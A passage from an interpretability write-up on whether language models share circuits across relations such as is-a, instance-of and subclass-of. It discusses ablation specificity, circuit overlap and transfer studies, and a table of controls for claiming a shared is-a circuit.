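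This is reuse across relations, but the relations are similar. A city and a university are both in a country, and the intermediate answer is always a country. The heads might also be moving a country that earlier parts of the model had already identified.

Researchers could use the same design to compare instance-of with subclass-of. One prompt could ask how Lassie, a fictional dog, feeds her young, and another could ask what covers a sparrow's body. If the model represents "mammal" in the same form for an individual and for a species, inserting the relevant heads' output from the first prompt into the second should change the second answer from feathers to fur. Inserting "milk", the answer to the first question, would not cause that change.

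### How much overlap proves

Shared parts are weak evidence of a shared mechanism if unrelated tasks share just as many. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five open models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and two sets of school science questions.

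In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 parts. Fourteen were whole MLPs, half of all the MLPs in the model, and three were attention heads. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to whatever matters in the task, such as digits in addition and names in indirect object identification. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the rest of the prompt.

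Across the five models, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means they are identical. Tasks as different as addition and science questions overlap by about that much. GPT-2 small's circuits for hypernyms and for a capital's country have a similar overlap, 58%. The models and circuit sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but the 58% overlap alone is weak evidence that these two relations share more of their circuits than unrelated tasks do.

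The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. Li and Subramani used both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), a related method that calculates gradients differently. On the same task, the two methods found circuits that overlapped by only 0.23.

They also measured specificity by ablation. Suppose a model's accuracy on addition falls by 60 points when they ablate the addition circuit, and by an average of 55 points when they ablate the other five circuits. The specificity gap is 5 points. These are the average gaps they found:

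| Unit | EAP-IG | RelP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

When circuits were built from attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Yet on most tasks the circuits passed the usual test of necessity, because ablating them did more damage than ablating the same number and kind of random components.

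The parts of a circuit that aren't shared with another circuit aren't necessarily specific to its task. For each pair of tasks, the researchers ablated the parts that belonged to one circuit and not the other. In most cases, this hurt the other tasks at least as much as the task the parts came from. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLPs. For is-a, this means that a circuit of whole heads and MLPs may look the same for sparrows, hammers and arithmetic, while a circuit of neurons may differ even between sparrows and salmon. Some neurons do recur, since the relation-specific neurons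 described earlier affected facts about new subjects. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

### Overlap and transfer

Overlap may not predict whether a circuit works for another relation. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) studied relations between statements, such as cause and contrast. In one example, "Bob is hungry, so" should continue with "he goes to the canteen", while "Bob is hungry, but" should continue with "the canteen is closed". They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to choose the right continuation and found a separate circuit for each of 13 relations.

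They then used the 200 most important connections in each circuit to handle the other 12 relations. Any two circuits shared about 80 to 120 of these connections, but the size of the overlap did not correlate with how well one circuit did the other's task (r = −0.007). This may be partly because the overlaps were too similar in size for a correlation to show. When the researchers tested circuits on a collection of texts from other genres, circuits with more overlap tended to transfer better (r = 0.44). Rai, Geva and Yao compared variants of the same task and also found that overlap was a poor guide to transfer.

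Miao and Kan's other comparison matters more for is-a. They tested the indirect-object circuit on their task. That circuit has nothing to do with cause or contrast and shared only about 20 connections with the new circuits, but it still reached about 50% faithfulness. For two relations, the ones expressed by "and" and "in other words", it matched or beat the circuits made for the task. Random sets of connections of the same size had almost no faithfulness.

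A subclass-of circuit that recovered half of a model's performance on instance-of would easily beat a random circuit, but an unrelated language circuit might do just as well. The circuit that Kim and colleagues found for one form of syllogism also passed the ablation tests on several other forms, but it still needs to be compared with unrelated language circuits on those forms.

### Is general-purpose machinery a form of reuse?

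Li and Subramani answer their own criticism by arguing that low specificity is a problem only if each task should have its own circuit. Training might instead favour general operations that a model can apply to many tasks, such as retrieving a word or linking a name to a description. This could partly explain why models can handle new kinds of prompt. On this view, the shared parts are worth studying for their own sake.

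The reply is fair and fits the evidence on relations. The model is reusing heads if the same ones find Mary's dog for a question about its kind and John's city for a question about its country. Building separate heads for every relation would waste much of the model's capacity.

A head that finds the right item isn't an is-a circuit, because it can do the same for other relations. General matching also can't explain how a model would reject an invalid inference such as "Socrates is a human, human is a species, so Socrates is a species." For that, the model needs information about which relation each premise expresses.

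The same heads could carry that information as different signals, as Franco and colleagues found in the indirect-object task. A list of the heads used for each relation would then show complete overlap, even though the model distinguishes the relations. To detect the difference, researchers would have to compare directions within the heads' outputs.

### Controls for a claim of a shared is-a circuit

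These results suggest several controls for any claim that subclass-of and instance-of share a circuit:

| Control | What it guards against |
| --- | --- |
| Find a circuit on each relation separately, and test each one on both | A single circuit that combines two separate mechanisms |
| Repeat each search with new examples of the same relation | Mistaking ordinary variation between searches for a difference between relations |
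| Ablate random parts of the same number and kind, in the same layers | Damage that would follow from removing any parts |
| Test the circuit on unrelated tasks with the same answer format | Parts that every task needs, or that only produce a noun or a verdict |
| Change the wording between the search and the test | Parts that respond to a phrase such as "is a kind of" |
| Use prompts in which copying or avoiding a repeated word gives the wrong answer | Copying heads and suppression heads |
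| Look for backup heads when an ablation has no effect | Self-repair that hides a shared part |
| Swap the class between prompts that use different relations | Parts that matter for both relations but carry different information |
| Include invalid chains, such as Socrates, human and species | A mechanism that follows any link |

Results on unrelated tasks matter most for interpreting an ablation. Suppose ablating a subclass-of circuit lowers accuracy by 40 points on subclass-of and 36 on instance-of. If it also lowers accuracy by 35 points on a task about the colours of objects, the circuit is probably general-purpose. If accuracy on the colour task falls by only 5 points, the two class relations share something that the colour task doesn't use.

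Part-of would then be a useful third relation to test. A loss of about 36 points would suggest that the circuit handles hierarchies of any kind, while a loss of about 5 would suggest that it is specific to classes.
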